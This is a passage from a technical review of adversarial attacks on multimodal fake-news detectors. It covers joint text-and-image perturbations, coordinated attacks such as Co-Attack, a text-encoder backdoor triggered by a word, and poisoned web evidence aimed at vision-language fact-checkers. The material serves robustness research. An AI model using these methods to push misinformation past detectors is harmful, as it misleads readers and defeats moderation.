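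The remaining scenario is for posts with a realistic picture and a text that reveals they are fake. The developer plants a backdoor in the text encoder, triggered by the word "well", and the user adds FGSM noise to the picture. Chen and colleagues say such posts are more likely to get past the detector.

The paper illustrates each scenario with an example post but reports no accuracy for either scenario with a backdoor. Its only results for a joint attack are for FGSM with VIPER, in a chart in the introduction. The chart uses a VIPER probability of 0.1, while the scenario with those two attacks uses 0.4, which changes about four times as many characters.

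### Is 40% worse than 30%?

The paper's abstract says the detectors perform worse when text and images are attacked together than when either is attacked alone. According to the introduction, joint attacks cut the accuracy of all five detectors on Twitter from above 70% to near 40%. But the results section says attacks on images alone cut accuracy to about 30%. Both experiments used FGSM at ε = 0.1, so the joint attack appears to have done less damage.

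The introduction's chart also shows text-only and image-only attacks, and the joint attack may have been the most damaging of the three in that experiment. If so, accuracy under the image-only attack must have been above 40% there, compared with about 30% in the results section. The two experiments must then have differed in some other way, such as the choice of posts, but Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

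If the conditions were the same, adding VIPER made the attack weaker. An attacker who can alter both parts can leave the text alone, so the best joint attack must do at least as much damage as the best image attack with the same ε. But VIPER changes text at random and can remove words that were pushing the detector towards the wrong label. FGSM's gradient also depends on the text. If the researchers calculated it with the original caption and altered the caption afterwards, the image noise was no longer tailored to the post.

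A clear test would run four conditions (no attack, text only, image only and both) on the same posts with the same settings. It would then count the posts whose predicted label changed only under the joint attack, like the MVAE example, and the posts whose label changed under a single attack but not under the joint one.

### Joint attacks on related detectors

Many researchers expect joint attacks to do more damage. Kapoor and colleagues, for instance, argue that the threat grows because a multimodal model has the weaknesses of every modality it uses. The best support comes from research on hateful-meme detectors. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) tested a transfer attack in which the attacker trained a substitute model on the target's own training data.

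Image changes flipped 44% of originally correct labels on average, and text changes flipped 16% to 19%. If the two worked independently, together they would flip about 54%. Changing both flipped 73% for the worst-affected model, which concatenated text and image vectors, and 67% for another. The comparison exaggerates the gain, because the 73% comes from one model and the 44% is an average. But Evtimov and colleagues note that these two models hadn't stood out as vulnerable to either attack alone, so testing text and images separately would have missed their weakness.

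When the attacker had full access to the target, image changes alone flipped 98% of labels in models that retrained their image encoder, so altering the text as well could add almost nothing. A joint attack is therefore most useful to an attacker whose knowledge or budget is too limited for a strong attack on text or images alone.

*VLDBench* (Raza, Vayani and colleagues, 2025) tested models on news articles with pictures. It altered the text with synonyms, misspellings and negations, and the images with blur, noise and resizing. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a large vision-language model, the F1 score fell by 2.0 points with altered text, 2.8 with altered images and 10.2 with both. The joint loss is more than twice the sum of the two separate losses. This could happen if the model's margin on many articles was just large enough to withstand either change alone, but not both.

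However, this evidence has problems. The negations may have made some of the original labels wrong. Raza and colleagues also list losses from image changes for text-only models. The text-only InternLM2 has the same five scores in this test as InternVL2, which uses images, although another table gives the two models very different F1 scores. In a separate comparison, the joint attack appears to lower accuracy by 22.36 points, but this figure is the difference between a text-only model's accuracy without an attack and a different model's accuracy under attack.

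The browser tool in *PP3D*, which detects manipulative web pages such as fake virus warnings, also failed badly when researchers altered both the image and the text. Its design is similar to that of the older fake-news detectors. It concatenates an image vector of 576 numbers with a text vector of 128 and passes the result to a small classifier. The researchers altered page images with PGD and text with a language model. The table shows the share of malicious pages the tool caught when set to flag 1% of harmless pages.

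| Image change (ε) | Text change | Pages caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% |
| 2/255 | Small typing errors | 96.8% |
| 4/255 | Light rewording | 81.6% |
| 8/255 | Misleading insertions or reordering | 84.0% |
| 16/255 | Meaning reversed | 56.4% |
| 32/255 | Meaning obscured or broken | 4.0% |

The researchers strengthened the text and image changes together at each level and didn't test either alone, so the fall to 4% could be almost entirely due to the images. The stronger text changes are also unrealistic, because a fake virus warning would be much less likely to persuade readers if its text said the opposite or made no sense.

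The tool reads its text from a screenshot, so a real attacker would have to alter the picture to make the text-reading software produce the wrong words. The researchers skipped this step and changed the extracted text directly. Their results show how the classifier responds when both inputs are wrong, but not how easily an attacker could cause those errors.

### When two attacks get in each other's way

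In a detector that compares the text with the image, the effects of attacking each may not add up. Suppose the detector treats a poor match between caption and picture as a sign of a fake, and measures the match by the cosine similarity of their vectors. In one fake post, the vectors are 60° apart, so the similarity is 0.5. An attack on the picture that turns its vector 60° towards the caption's raises the similarity to 1. So does an attack on the caption that turns its vector 60° towards the picture's. If the attacker makes both changes without coordinating them, the vectors swap places and are still 60° apart, so the combined attack leaves the similarity at 0.5.

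In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) found a milder version of this problem, which they call a "1+1<1" effect. They attacked ALBEF and TCL, two general image-text models, on visual entailment, the task of deciding whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Every picture in the test supported its sentence, and an attack succeeded if the model changed its answer. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 2/255 and replace one token of the text.

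| Attack | Success on ALBEF | Success on TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 77.30% | 72.47% |
| Image and text, chosen independently | 70.57% | 66.46% |
| Image and text, coordinated | 79.27% | 76.43% |

Adding an independent text change made the image attack six or seven points less successful. Zhang and colleagues' coordinated method, Co-Attack, avoids this by changing the text first and then choosing image noise to suit the new text. Text comes first because it is harder to fine-tune than pixels. For models that produce one fused vector m from the image and text, the noise maximises

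L(m(I′, T′), m(I, T′)) + α · L(m(I′, T′), m(I, T))

Here T and I are the original text and image, T′ and I′ are the altered versions, and L measures how far apart two fused vectors are. The first term rewards noise that moves the fused vector away from where the altered text alone had put it. The second, with weight α = 3, rewards noise that moves it away from the original post's vector, which keeps the noise from cancelling the effect of the altered text.

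The coordinated attack beat the image-only attack by just two to four points, despite also replacing a word. Coordination helped more in one test of CLIP, in which the model had to find the right caption for a picture. Image noise alone succeeded 56.2% of the time and a text change alone 19.6%. The two together succeeded 64.0% of the time when chosen independently and 73.8% when coordinated.

Independent attacks on text and image don't always conflict. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ALBEF's fused vector instead of its final answer, altering both text and image succeeded 52.7% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the image alone and 33.2% for the text alone. Whether a second attack helps seems to depend on the model and on what each attack targets. Most fake-news detectors in the 2022 evaluation concatenate their text and image vectors, so they may be less prone to this conflict than a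 detector that directly measures the fit between text and image. Att-RNN may be an exception, because its attention mechanism lets altered text change the effect of the image noise.

### Coordinated attacks on an unfamiliar model

Co-Attack needs the target model's gradients. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks made with only a substitute model. Altering both text and image transferred better to other models than altering one. But whether the two were altered independently or in coordination, the attacks became much less effective when transferred, even between ALBEF and TCL, which have the same architecture.

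Lu and colleagues trace about half of the failures they analysed to pictures having several suitable captions. Co-Attack pushes a picture away from one caption, but in another model the altered picture may end up close to a different correct caption. Their method therefore uses several captions and several resized copies of the picture. It alters the captions to move them away from the picture, alters the picture to move it away from all the new captions, and then adjusts the caption again. When attacks built on ALBEF were used against TCL, this raised the success rate by 9.78% to 30.21% over the best earlier method.

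These gains may not carry over fully to fake-news detection, where each post has one caption and the detector assigns one of two labels instead of choosing among several correct captions. An attacker who trains a substitute detector still faces the problem that an attack tuned closely to one model's way of matching text and images may fail on another.

Later researchers have used Co-Attack as a standard test. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) used a 100-step version to evaluate a defence that covers both text and images. *The Security-Safety Continuum of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that joint attacks on image-text retrieval were more successful and harder to defend against than attacks on one modality. The best defence against Co-Attack combined image compression with a text-correction tool, but accuracy with it was still only about 50%.

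### What would a fair comparison look like?

Most of these tests give the joint attack the full image budget and the full text budget. An attacker who can change more should usually do more damage, so these tests don't show that spreading changes over both text and image is a better strategy than changing only one. To test that, researchers would need to give joint and single attacks the same total budget.

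In the additive example, suppose the text attack and the image attack require the same effort, and half the effort produces half the effect. Putting all the effort into the image removes 2.0 from the score. Splitting it equally removes 0.5 through the text and 1.0 through the image, or 1.5 in total. The joint attack does less damage because it diverts effort from the more effective image attack.

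Splitting an attack between text and image makes sense when the returns from strengthening a single attack diminish. If a half-strength image attack already removes 1.8, adding a half-strength text attack brings the total to 2.3, more than the 2.0 from a full-strength image attack alone. Diminishing returns are plausible for the five detectors, since their accuracy was almost the same at ε = 0.01 as at ε = 0.1. An attacker could probably use much less image noise and do almost as much damage.

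Researchers can measure the resources an attack uses in several ways. *VLATTACK* (2023) fixes the number of image-attack steps, N. The attack uses N_s of them on the image alone and, if that fails, divides the rest equally among K altered texts, so that each gets (N − N_s)/K steps, rounded down. With 40 steps, 20 of them used on the image alone, and five altered texts, each text would get four steps. This controls the computation used on the image, but the text changes are not counted in the N steps.

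For fake news, it would make more sense to compare the success rates of text-only, image-only and joint attacks at settings where people notice the tampering equally often. Researchers could find these settings by showing altered posts to readers. They would also need to check that the posts were still false. By this measure, VIPER at a probability of 0.4 may be a poor addition to FGSM, since its changes are easy to spot and did little damage alone.

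## Is the image really the weaker side?

Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should worry more about attacks on images than on text. In their tests, altered images lowered accuracy by more than 30% and altered text by less than 10%. They say the gap arises because detectors rely more on images than on text, and that attacking a strongly biased detector takes half the effort or less.

Both steps of this argument are open to question. The image attacks may have done more damage because they were allowed to change more of the post. And even if a detector relies heavily on pictures, pictures aren't necessarily easy to attack.

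### Did both attacks get the same budget?

The limits on the image and text attacks have no common unit, although Chen and colleagues say they compared the two at the "same perturbation ratio". One limits how much each colour value can change, and the other limits the share of characters that can change. FGSM can therefore alter every colour value in the picture, while HotFlip can alter at most one in ten characters.

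Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, could use one numerical budget for both inputs because they worked mostly with sound and video. Both consist of continuous values, so the researchers could limit the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input. Letters have no such distance, and even for sound and video, changes of equal distance may not be equally easy for people to notice.

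Comparing FGSM with VIPER is also uneven, because only FGSM uses the detector's gradients. HotFlip is a fairer comparison for FGSM because it uses them as well. It too did little damage, which is the study's best evidence that images are the weaker side.

This evidence is still limited, because HotFlip may not have worked as intended on these detectors, and attacks that replace whole words might have done more damage. The hateful-meme tests by Evtimov and colleagues had similar results, but they didn't match the image and text budgets either.

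### Matching budgets by what people notice

Researchers could use human readers to put the two budgets on a common scale. Each participant would see one post at a time, without the original for comparison, and say whether someone had tampered with it. Half of the posts would be altered, so guessing would give 50% correct answers on average. The unaltered posts would show how often people mistake ordinary typos or grainy photographs for an attack.

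The researchers would then vary the strength of each attack. Suppose participants are right 60% of the time for pictures at ε = 0.05 and also for captions with 5% of their letters changed. These settings would count as equally noticeable, and the researchers could compare the share of correct labels each attack flips. They should repeat this at several levels of noticeability, because one attack may do more damage when changes must be almost invisible and the other when readers tolerate some oddities.

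A comparison of equally noticeable attacks could well support Chen and colleagues. Their image attacks did almost as much damage at ε = 0.01 as at 0.1, and a change of 0.01 would be hard to see. A misspelled word is easier to spot, so a letter attack that was equally hard to notice might be able to change very little of the text. But a fluent rewording may be as hard to notice as faint noise, and the study didn't test one on English text.

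If an attacker wants people to believe a fake post, how credible readers find the altered version might matter more than how noticeable the changes are.

### Swapping texts and pictures

Chen and colleagues' claim about reliance comes from the test in which they swapped texts, and then pictures, between real and fake posts about the same event. Swapping texts had little effect on accuracy, but swapping pictures had a large one, especially on fake posts, where accuracy fell to 6.44%.

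The researchers don't state which label counted as correct after a swap, but the results make sense if each post kept its old label. The test then had four conditions:

| What changed | Text comes from | Picture comes from | Label counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a real post | Fake post | Real post | Real | Little change |
| Picture of a fake post | Fake post | Real post | Fake | 6.44% accuracy |
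| Text of a fake post | Real post | Fake post | Fake | Little change |
| Picture of a real post | Real post | Fake post | Real | Smaller drop |

The top two rows contain the same kind of post, a fake text with a real post's picture. If a detector labels 93.56% of such posts real, its accuracy is 6.44% when "fake" counts as correct and 93.56% when "real" does. In both cases the detector's answer follows the picture, so the high accuracy under the text swap and the low accuracy under the image swap may be the same behaviour scored in two ways.

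This is good evidence that the detectors relied on pictures, but much weaker evidence that they made mistakes, because the labels in the Twitter dataset depend heavily on the picture. REVEAL (2015), a technical blog post about the challenge behind the dataset, starts its description of a fake with manipulated images, such as photoshopped ones. *SEMI-FND* (2022) gives the rule that a tweet is real if its picture shows the event the tweet refers to.

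By that rule, a fake post can count as real once it has a genuine picture of the right event, as the Mount Fuji tweet would. So some of the answers behind the 6.44% figure were probably correct, and the only way to tell how many is to check the new pairs by hand.

### A swap test with corrected labels

Tahmasebi, Hakimov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization for Multimodal Fake News Detection*, avoided this problem by deciding on the correct label after each change. They altered 100 real tweets from the 2015 version of the Twitter dataset and tested several detectors on them, including BDANN and SpotFake. The table shows how many of the altered tweets BDANN and SpotFake each labelled real.

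| Change | Correct label | BDANN: "real" | SpotFake: "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Real | 84 | 63 |
| Picture of a different event | Fake | 88 | 70 |
| Similar picture of the same event | Real | 85 | 82 |
| Text names a different event | Fake | 81 | 63 |

BDANN labelled almost the same number of tweets "real" whether the picture, the text or neither had changed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result of Chen and colleagues, because the new pictures came from elsewhere in the test set. If most of them belonged to real tweets, a detector that relied on the picture would still answer "real", but Tahmasebi and colleagues don't report how many did. Either way, neither detector detected mismatches between pictures and captions.

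Tahmasebi and colleagues also showed that training can change which input a detector responds to. Their CLIP-based detector at first caught 40 of the 100 tweets with a mismatched picture and 51 of those with a wrong event name. They then trained versions of it on additional news photographs and captions, some of which they had altered. The version trained on mismatched pictures caught 90 of the mismatched pictures but only 24 of the wrong names, while the version trained on wrong names caught 75 of the wrong names but only 20 of the mismatched pictures.

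So a detector's bias depends partly on the examples it learns from. But the extra training also lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set from 93% to about 70%.

### Shuffled pictures and cartoons

Chen and colleagues also shuffled the pictures at random among the test tweets and found that BDANN became much less accurate. Here too, the score depends on whether the label stays with the text or moves with the picture. Suppose that half of the tweets are fake and a detector uses only the picture. After the shuffle, it would be about 50% accurate against the tweets' original labels. If the labels moved with the pictures, its accuracy wouldn't change.

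Shuffling the pictures would also make some of the old labels wrong by the dataset's own rule, and it changes fewer tweets when many share a picture. In the 2015 test set, one picture accompanies nearly half of the tweets, and nearly half of those tweets would get the same picture back.

In the cartoon test, the researchers used CycleGAN, an image-translation network, to turn people in fake-news pictures into cartoon characters. They trained it on photographs of celebrities' faces and 50,000 anime faces from a Google search. BDANN's accuracy on the cartoon pictures was 36.30%. This change is probably less likely than a swap to make the "fake" label wrong, because the picture still doesn't show what the tweet claims.

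But the conversion changed the images' resolution as well as their style. The researchers converted all the images to 64 by 64 pixels, while BDANN's image encoder expects 224 by 224. The cartoons had about a twelfth as many pixels as the encoder expects, and enlarging them would have made them blurry. To separate the effects of style and resolution, the researchers could have shrunk the original photographs to 64 by 64, enlarged them again and tested BDANN on the results.

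The cartoon test also has no counterpart for text. Chen and colleagues could have rewritten the same tweets in another style, as Wu and colleagues did with news articles. Without such a test, the result shows that BDANN handles unfamiliar pictures badly, but not that it handles them worse than unfamiliar text.

### A dataset with 410 training pictures

The Twitter dataset itself may have led detectors to rely on the picture. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) counts 16,440 training tweets but only 410 pictures, so each picture appears with about 40 different texts on average. The test set has 1,090 tweets and 104 pictures. *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* considers the dataset too small to train its detector because it has so few distinct images.

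A picture that appears 40 times produces the same image vector each time, while the text keeps changing. If all 40 tweets have the same label, a detector can get a low training loss by memorising the picture's label. This wouldn't directly help with the test tweets, which cover other events. But it leaves little training signal for learning from the text, so the detector may continue to ignore the text when the pictures are new.

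Papadopoulos and colleagues tested for this by training detectors on CLIP's vectors with and without each input. The corrected figures come from a second run, which didn't use the test set to choose the detectors' settings. Papadopoulos and colleagues inspected the code for MVAE and SpotFake and concluded that the designers of both had used the test set to choose settings, which tends to inflate accuracy.

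| Input | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 74.7% | n/a |
| Image only | 83.7% | 81.0% |
| Both, concatenated | 80.5% | 77.3% |
| Both, combined with attention | 79.7% | 76.7% |

The image-only detector was the most accurate, so adding the text lowered accuracy. In one example, the researchers gave the attention-based detector the same picture with three different captions, and it labeled all three pairs "true". They suggest this bias toward images arises because pictures repeat much more often than texts do, and because many of the fakes are doctored photographs with captions that merely support them, which can be detected without the caption.

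The bias can also favor the text. COSMOS is a test set of 1,700 captioned images, many of which pair a false claim with an only loosely related picture. On this set, the best text-only detector scored 72.6%, while the matching detectors that used both text and images scored 66.9% and 61.8%. On a dataset like COSMOS, the swap test by Chen and colleagues might have shown that detectors relied on the text.

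Papadopoulos and colleagues built a new test set, also called VERITE, to remove these shortcuts. It has 338 true pairs, 338 pairs with a false caption and 324 pairs with an image from another context. Each image appears once with a true caption and once with a false one. An image-only detector must give both pairs the same answer, so it can't be right about both. Likewise, most true captions appear once with the right image and once with a wrong one.

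VERITE has three labels, so guessing would give about 33% accuracy. The best detector with both inputs reached 52.1%, compared with 43.7% for the text-only version and 34.8% for the image-only version. That is low, but the detector had to use both inputs to reach it. If researchers ran image and text attacks on a set like this, they could be more confident that any gap between the attacks' effects wasn't due to a shortcut in the data.

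### Do detectors rely on images in newer datasets?

Sharma and Patil provide much broader evidence of how much detectors rely on each input. They trained 675 detectors on both text and images across three newer datasets: MMFakeBench, which mixes fakes from several sources; MiRAGeNews, which contains AI-generated news; and Raza and colleagues' VLDBench. They then removed one input at test time and measured the drop in performance. On average, removing the image lowered macro-precision by 13.42 points and accuracy by 16.93, while removing the text lowered them by 4.83 and 5.78.

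They also used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its input features according to how much each contributed. Image features accounted for 61.57% of the total on average and outweighed text features in 81.6% of detectors. The share was about the same for all three fusion methods. Two of those methods give the final classifier equal numbers of image and text scores, which suggests that the images' larger share isn't just due to image vectors being longer.

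The datasets differed considerably, however:

| Dataset | Macro-precision lost without text | Macro-precision lost without image | Image share of SHAP contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 6.61 points | 9.62 points | 53.8% |
| MiRAGeNews | 6.48 points | 21.68 points | 67.1% |
| VLDBench | 1.39 points | 8.96 points | 63.8% |

Images mattered more on average in all three datasets, but only slightly more in MMFakeBench. The large gap in MiRAGeNews might be due to visible traces left by image generators. For VLDBench, the study may underestimate the value of the text, because the text encoders read at most 64 tokens, which would cut off most of a news article.

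Removal tests can also exaggerate how much a detector relies on an input. Sharma and Patil don't describe what they put in place of a missing input, and a classifier may give unreliable results on values unlike any in its training data. This seems to have happened to logistic regression with late fusion on MiRAGeNews. Without the image, its macro-precision fell from 91.4% to 47.9%, but its AUROC fell only from 96.5% to 87.3%. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real post. The detector could still rank posts well using the text, so much of the lost precision probably came from its scores shifting past the cut-off between the two labels.

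The choice of image encoder also mattered more than the choice of text encoder, with an average spread of 7.46 points between image encoders and 1.99 between text encoders. But the image encoders ranged from VGG-16, which is similar to VGG19, to SigLIP, while the text encoders were all fairly similar language models. A more varied set of text encoders might have produced a larger spread.

Much of what the detectors learned was specific to their dataset. When Sharma and Patil trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, macro-precision was 8.33 to 36.30 points lower than for detectors trained on the second dataset. Detectors trained on MiRAGeNews had an AUROC of 48.88% on VLDBench, slightly worse than guessing. Transfer was also worst between the two datasets on which detectors relied most on images. Dataset-specific clues in the images could explain this, but so could differences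 in topic or in what counts as fake. The researchers didn't repeat the removal tests across datasets.

In other data, text is more useful than images. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Modality Disruption in Multimodal Fake News Detection*, studied short videos with titles, sound and still frames. On the Chinese dataset FakeSV, a text-only detector was 74.31% accurate and an image-only one 68.53%. Combining text with sound raised accuracy to 82.29%, but using all four inputs (text, sound, still images and video) lowered it to 78.12%.

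Liu and colleagues call this modality disruption. They argue that exaggerated titles and flashy effects can mislead a detector without changing whether the news is true. Their own detector, which filters out features that seem unhelpful, reached 82.84%, only slightly better than text and sound alone. Like Sharma and Patil, they did not attack the detectors they tested, so the results concern how useful each input is on ordinary posts.

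### Reliance and weakness are different things

Yang and colleagues offer a way to separate how much a model relies on an input from how easily an attacker can exploit that input. They analyse models that concatenate two vectors and pass them to a linear classifier. For a post with the correct label, the lead of that label over the wrong one is

G = c_I ζ_I + c_T ζ_T + β

Here ζ_I is the image margin, which measures how clearly the image vector favours the correct label, and c_I is the classifier's weight on this margin. ζ_T and c_T are the same quantities for the text, and β is a constant. The model's prediction changes when G falls to zero.

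The analysis also needs a measure of sensitivity, τ_I, which is the most that the image margin can change for each unit of change in the picture. If an attacker changes the picture by a distance d, the margin falls by at most τ_I d and the lead by at most c_I τ_I d. The smallest change that could flip the label is therefore

- for the image alone: at least G / (c_I τ_I)
- for the text alone: at least G / (c_T τ_T)
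- for both together: at least G / √((c_I τ_I)² + (c_T τ_T)²)

The first two limits have the same numerator, G, so the input with the larger product of weight and sensitivity has the weaker guarantee. Suppose that G = 3 and the classifier gives the image twice the weight of the text (c_I = 2, c_T = 1), but the image encoder is fairly stable (τ_I = 0.5) and the text encoder isn't (τ_T = 3). An image attack then needs a change of at least 3, while a text attack might succeed with a change of 1, so the text has the weaker guarantee even though the model relies more on the image.

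These limits guarantee that smaller changes will fail, but not that a change of that size will succeed. The problem of units also remains. For a fake-news detector, τ_I might be measured per unit of pixel change and τ_T per replaced word, so comparing the two products still requires deciding how much pixel change is equivalent to replacing one word.

Reliance can also weaken a model during training. When one input is enough to classify the training examples correctly, the model learns little from the other input, whose margin stays small. G is then smaller than it could have been, so an attacker can reduce it to zero with a smaller change.

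Yang and colleagues ran their tests on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips in which the model has to recognise an activity from vision and sound. They compared ordinary training with their own method, which strengthens the neglected input and adjusts the weights. The table shows accuracy when one input was missing and when PGD altered one input within the same distance limit.

| Training | Unaltered | Vision missing | Sound missing | Vision attacked | Sound attacked |
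|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 48.0% | 23.0% | 61.6% | 11.0% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 75.8% | 56.0% | 59.1% | 68.2% | 32.7% |

With ordinary training, the model relied more on sound than on vision, and attacks on sound did far more damage. Chen and colleagues describe the same pattern for images. The new method made the model rely slightly less on sound than on vision, but attacks on sound still did much more damage, so reliance alone can't explain the gap.

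The Weibo results suggest something similar for fake news. In the original tests of EANN, a text-only model was about 15 points more accurate on Weibo than an image-only one, so the text appears to be the more useful input there. The Weibo data also have about as many pictures as posts, so detectors couldn't have learned to rely on a few repeated pictures and ignore the text. Even so, image attacks did far more damage than text attacks on Weibo.

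A likely explanation is that an attacker can move the image vector a long way by slightly changing many pixels, even when the picture normally contributes less than the text. If so, training a detector to rely less on pictures may not reduce the damage from image attacks, and the designer would have to repeat the attacks on the retrained detector to find out.

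## Do detectors built on large vision-language models fail in the same way?

The five detectors in the 2022 evaluation were trained to recognise fake news on one dataset at a time. A large vision-language model (LVLM) can classify a post without that training, using general knowledge from its pretraining, and can search for evidence online. Pixel-level noise can still fool its image encoder, but an attacker may be able to change the verdict without it, using a new AI-generated picture or a false web page.

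### How an LVLM reaches a verdict

In the simplest design, the model receives the picture, the text and an instruction to label the post real or fake and explain why. It can check whether the picture fits the text and whether the claim agrees with what it learned in training. For the Mount Fuji tweet, it may have learned that lenticular clouds do form over the mountain, but that isn't enough to determine whether this photograph is genuine.

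Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Drifting Away from Truth*, used two kinds of search to retrieve evidence from outside the post. One looks for web pages that contain the post's picture and collects their titles. The other turns the post's text into search queries and finds related documents.

These searches can go wrong even without an attacker. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) notes that the queries may omit important words and the results may include irrelevant material, which makes detection less accurate.

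Retrieval also gives attackers something new to alter, because they can publish a web page without any access to the detector. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026), a system that retrieves evidence depends on its documents being trustworthy, a weakness that a system using only its own knowledge doesn't have. To work, a false document must resemble the claim closely enough to rank among the top results and be coherent enough to mislead the model that reads it.

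### DriftBench: the same news with a new picture

Li and colleagues built DriftBench, a benchmark published at the AAAI conference in 2026. They started with 2,000 real and 2,000 fake items from NewsCLIPpings, a dataset of captioned news photographs. Each fake pairs the picture from one genuine report with the caption from another. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite captions and the image generator FLUX.1 to make new pictures, which gave 16,000 items in eight categories.

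| Label | Picture | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Original | Original |
| Real | AI variant of the original | Original |
| Real | Original | Reworded |
| Real | AI variant of the original | Reworded |
| Fake | Original, from another report | Original |
| Fake | AI variant of that picture | Original |
| Fake | Original | Invented false story |
| Fake | Generated to match the false story | Invented false story |

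Three graduate students compared 160 altered items with the originals, 40 from each of the four categories meant to preserve the meaning. They judged that the core meaning survived in 98.6% of cases for real news and 96.6% for fakes with an AI variant of the picture. This is a better check than most of the text attacks in earlier sections received, though the sample is small.

The researchers tested six detectors. Three were general-purpose models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-VL-Plus), which received the post and the titles of web pages containing the picture. The other three were designed for this task. SNIFFER is a fine-tuned model that searches for the picture online. CMIE looks for deeper links between the picture and the text, and tries to filter out irrelevant evidence. LEMMA writes its own search queries.

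Each cell in the table gives the value before and after an AI variant replaced the picture, with the text unchanged.

| Detector | Accuracy | Real posts labelled real | Fake posts labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3% → 64.4% | 75.6% → 35.7% | 91.1% → 93.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3% → 72.4% | 89.2% → 53.5% | 87.5% → 91.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 73.7% → 63.7% | 91.1% → 62.7% | 56.3% → 64.7% |
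| CMIE | 90.9% → 72.4% | 93.6% → 72.8% | 88.2% → 72.1% |
| SNIFFER | 84.3% → 73.5% | 93.2% → 76.0% | 76.2% → 71.1% |
| LEMMA | 79.6% → 68.9% | 92.8% → 83.1% | 66.5% → 54.7% |

All six detectors lost at least ten points of accuracy, even though nobody had optimised the new pictures to fool them. An attacker who generated several variants of a picture and could see the detector's score for each would probably lower accuracy further.

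Rewording the text had little effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 83.7% of real posts with reworded captions, down from 89.2%, and no other detector lost more than two points. Changing both the text and the picture usually did about as much harm as changing the picture alone. Text attacks also did much less damage than image attacks in the 2022 evaluation. But the two changes in DriftBench aren't equal in size either. A reworded caption keeps the same names and places, while an AI variant of the picture changes almost every pixel and may replace the people.

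### Mostly false alarms

For the three general-purpose models, the loss came entirely from real posts. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 24.4% of real posts with their original pictures and 64.3% with AI variants, while it caught slightly more fakes with the variants. Regenerating a fake post's picture would therefore not, on average, help it get past GPT-4o-mini, but someone could try to discredit a true report by reposting it with an AI variant of its photograph.

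False alarms matter even more on a site where most posts are real. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 posts are fake and GPT-4o-mini makes errors at the rates in the table. With the original pictures, it would flag about 232 real posts and 46 fakes. If AI variants replaced all the pictures, it would flag about 611 real posts and 47 fakes.

Li and colleagues describe a general bias towards answering "fake", with better recall on fakes, but their results support this only for the general-purpose models. CMIE, SNIFFER and LEMMA became worse at recognising both real and fake posts when the pictures were regenerated. CMIE missed 11.8% of fakes with the original pictures and 27.9% with the regenerated ones.

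The researchers give two reasons for the errors. The model may misinterpret the new picture, or the search may return worse evidence because the new picture doesn't appear anywhere else online. Both problems occur in one example, where the caption is about a 27-year-old returning to Afghanistan and the original photograph comes from Prince Harry's military service there. GPT-4o-mini accepted the post with the original photograph, partly because the page titles linked the picture to the prince. For the AI variant, the titles were about helicopters. GPT-4o-mini then described the picture as a soldier operating an Apache helicopter and labelled the post a mismatch because the caption didn't mention helicopters.

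Li and colleagues sorted the errors by hand, attributing more of those on real posts to misreading the post and more of those on fakes to poor evidence. A more direct test would give each detector the AI variant together with the evidence found for the original photograph. If accuracy recovered, the search would have caused the drop.

### Is a true report with an AI-made picture still real?

All these false alarms count as errors only because DriftBench keeps the label "real" when it replaces a photograph. The argument for this is that the caption is still true and the picture still conveys the same story. Newspapers also use drawings to illustrate true reports.

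Readers usually take a news photograph as evidence that something happened. A generated image of a soldier doesn't show Prince Harry, however closely the scene resembles the original. The student annotators judged only whether the new version had the same meaning, not whether it would mislead someone who believed the photograph was genuine. The Twitter dataset counts a tweet as real only if its picture shows the event itself, so these posts would probably count as fake under that rule.

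Other benchmarks also disagree about how to label AI-made images. In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) label an image by whether the situation it depicts is factual, however it was made. In *SynCred-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat every AI-made image as untrustworthy evidence, although they acknowledge that such images can contain true information. A detector that rejected every AI-made image would do badly on real posts in DriftBench and perfectly on the fakes in SynCred-Bench.

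The LVLMs in DriftBench seem unlikely to have rejected the posts mainly because they recognised the pictures as synthetic. If they had, many of the false alarms would be defensible. GPT-4o-mini's explanation in the Prince Harry example was a supposed mismatch and didn't mention AI. In SynCred-Bench, 15 models recognised on average only 31.2% of 600 AI-made images as synthetic, and GPT-4o recognised 20.7%. Those images were mostly notices, screenshots and documents containing false claims, so they are only roughly comparable to news photographs.

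Giving each post two labels would be clearer, one for whether the claim is true and another for whether the picture is a genuine record of the event. A detector could then score points for flagging a synthetic picture without having to label a true report false.

### When the whole story is invented

Detectors make the opposite error when AI generates both a false story and a matching picture. Ai and colleagues list synthetic media that coherently support a false story among the more sophisticated techniques detectors now face. The table shows how often each detector in DriftBench labelled posts "real", based on results in Li and colleagues' appendix.

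| Detector | True report, original | True report, AI picture and reworded text | Invented story, AI picture and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% | 34.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.2% | 45.4% | 24.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 91.1% | 61.9% | 54.3% |
| CMIE | 93.6% | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| SNIFFER | 93.2% | 74.8% | 82.1% |
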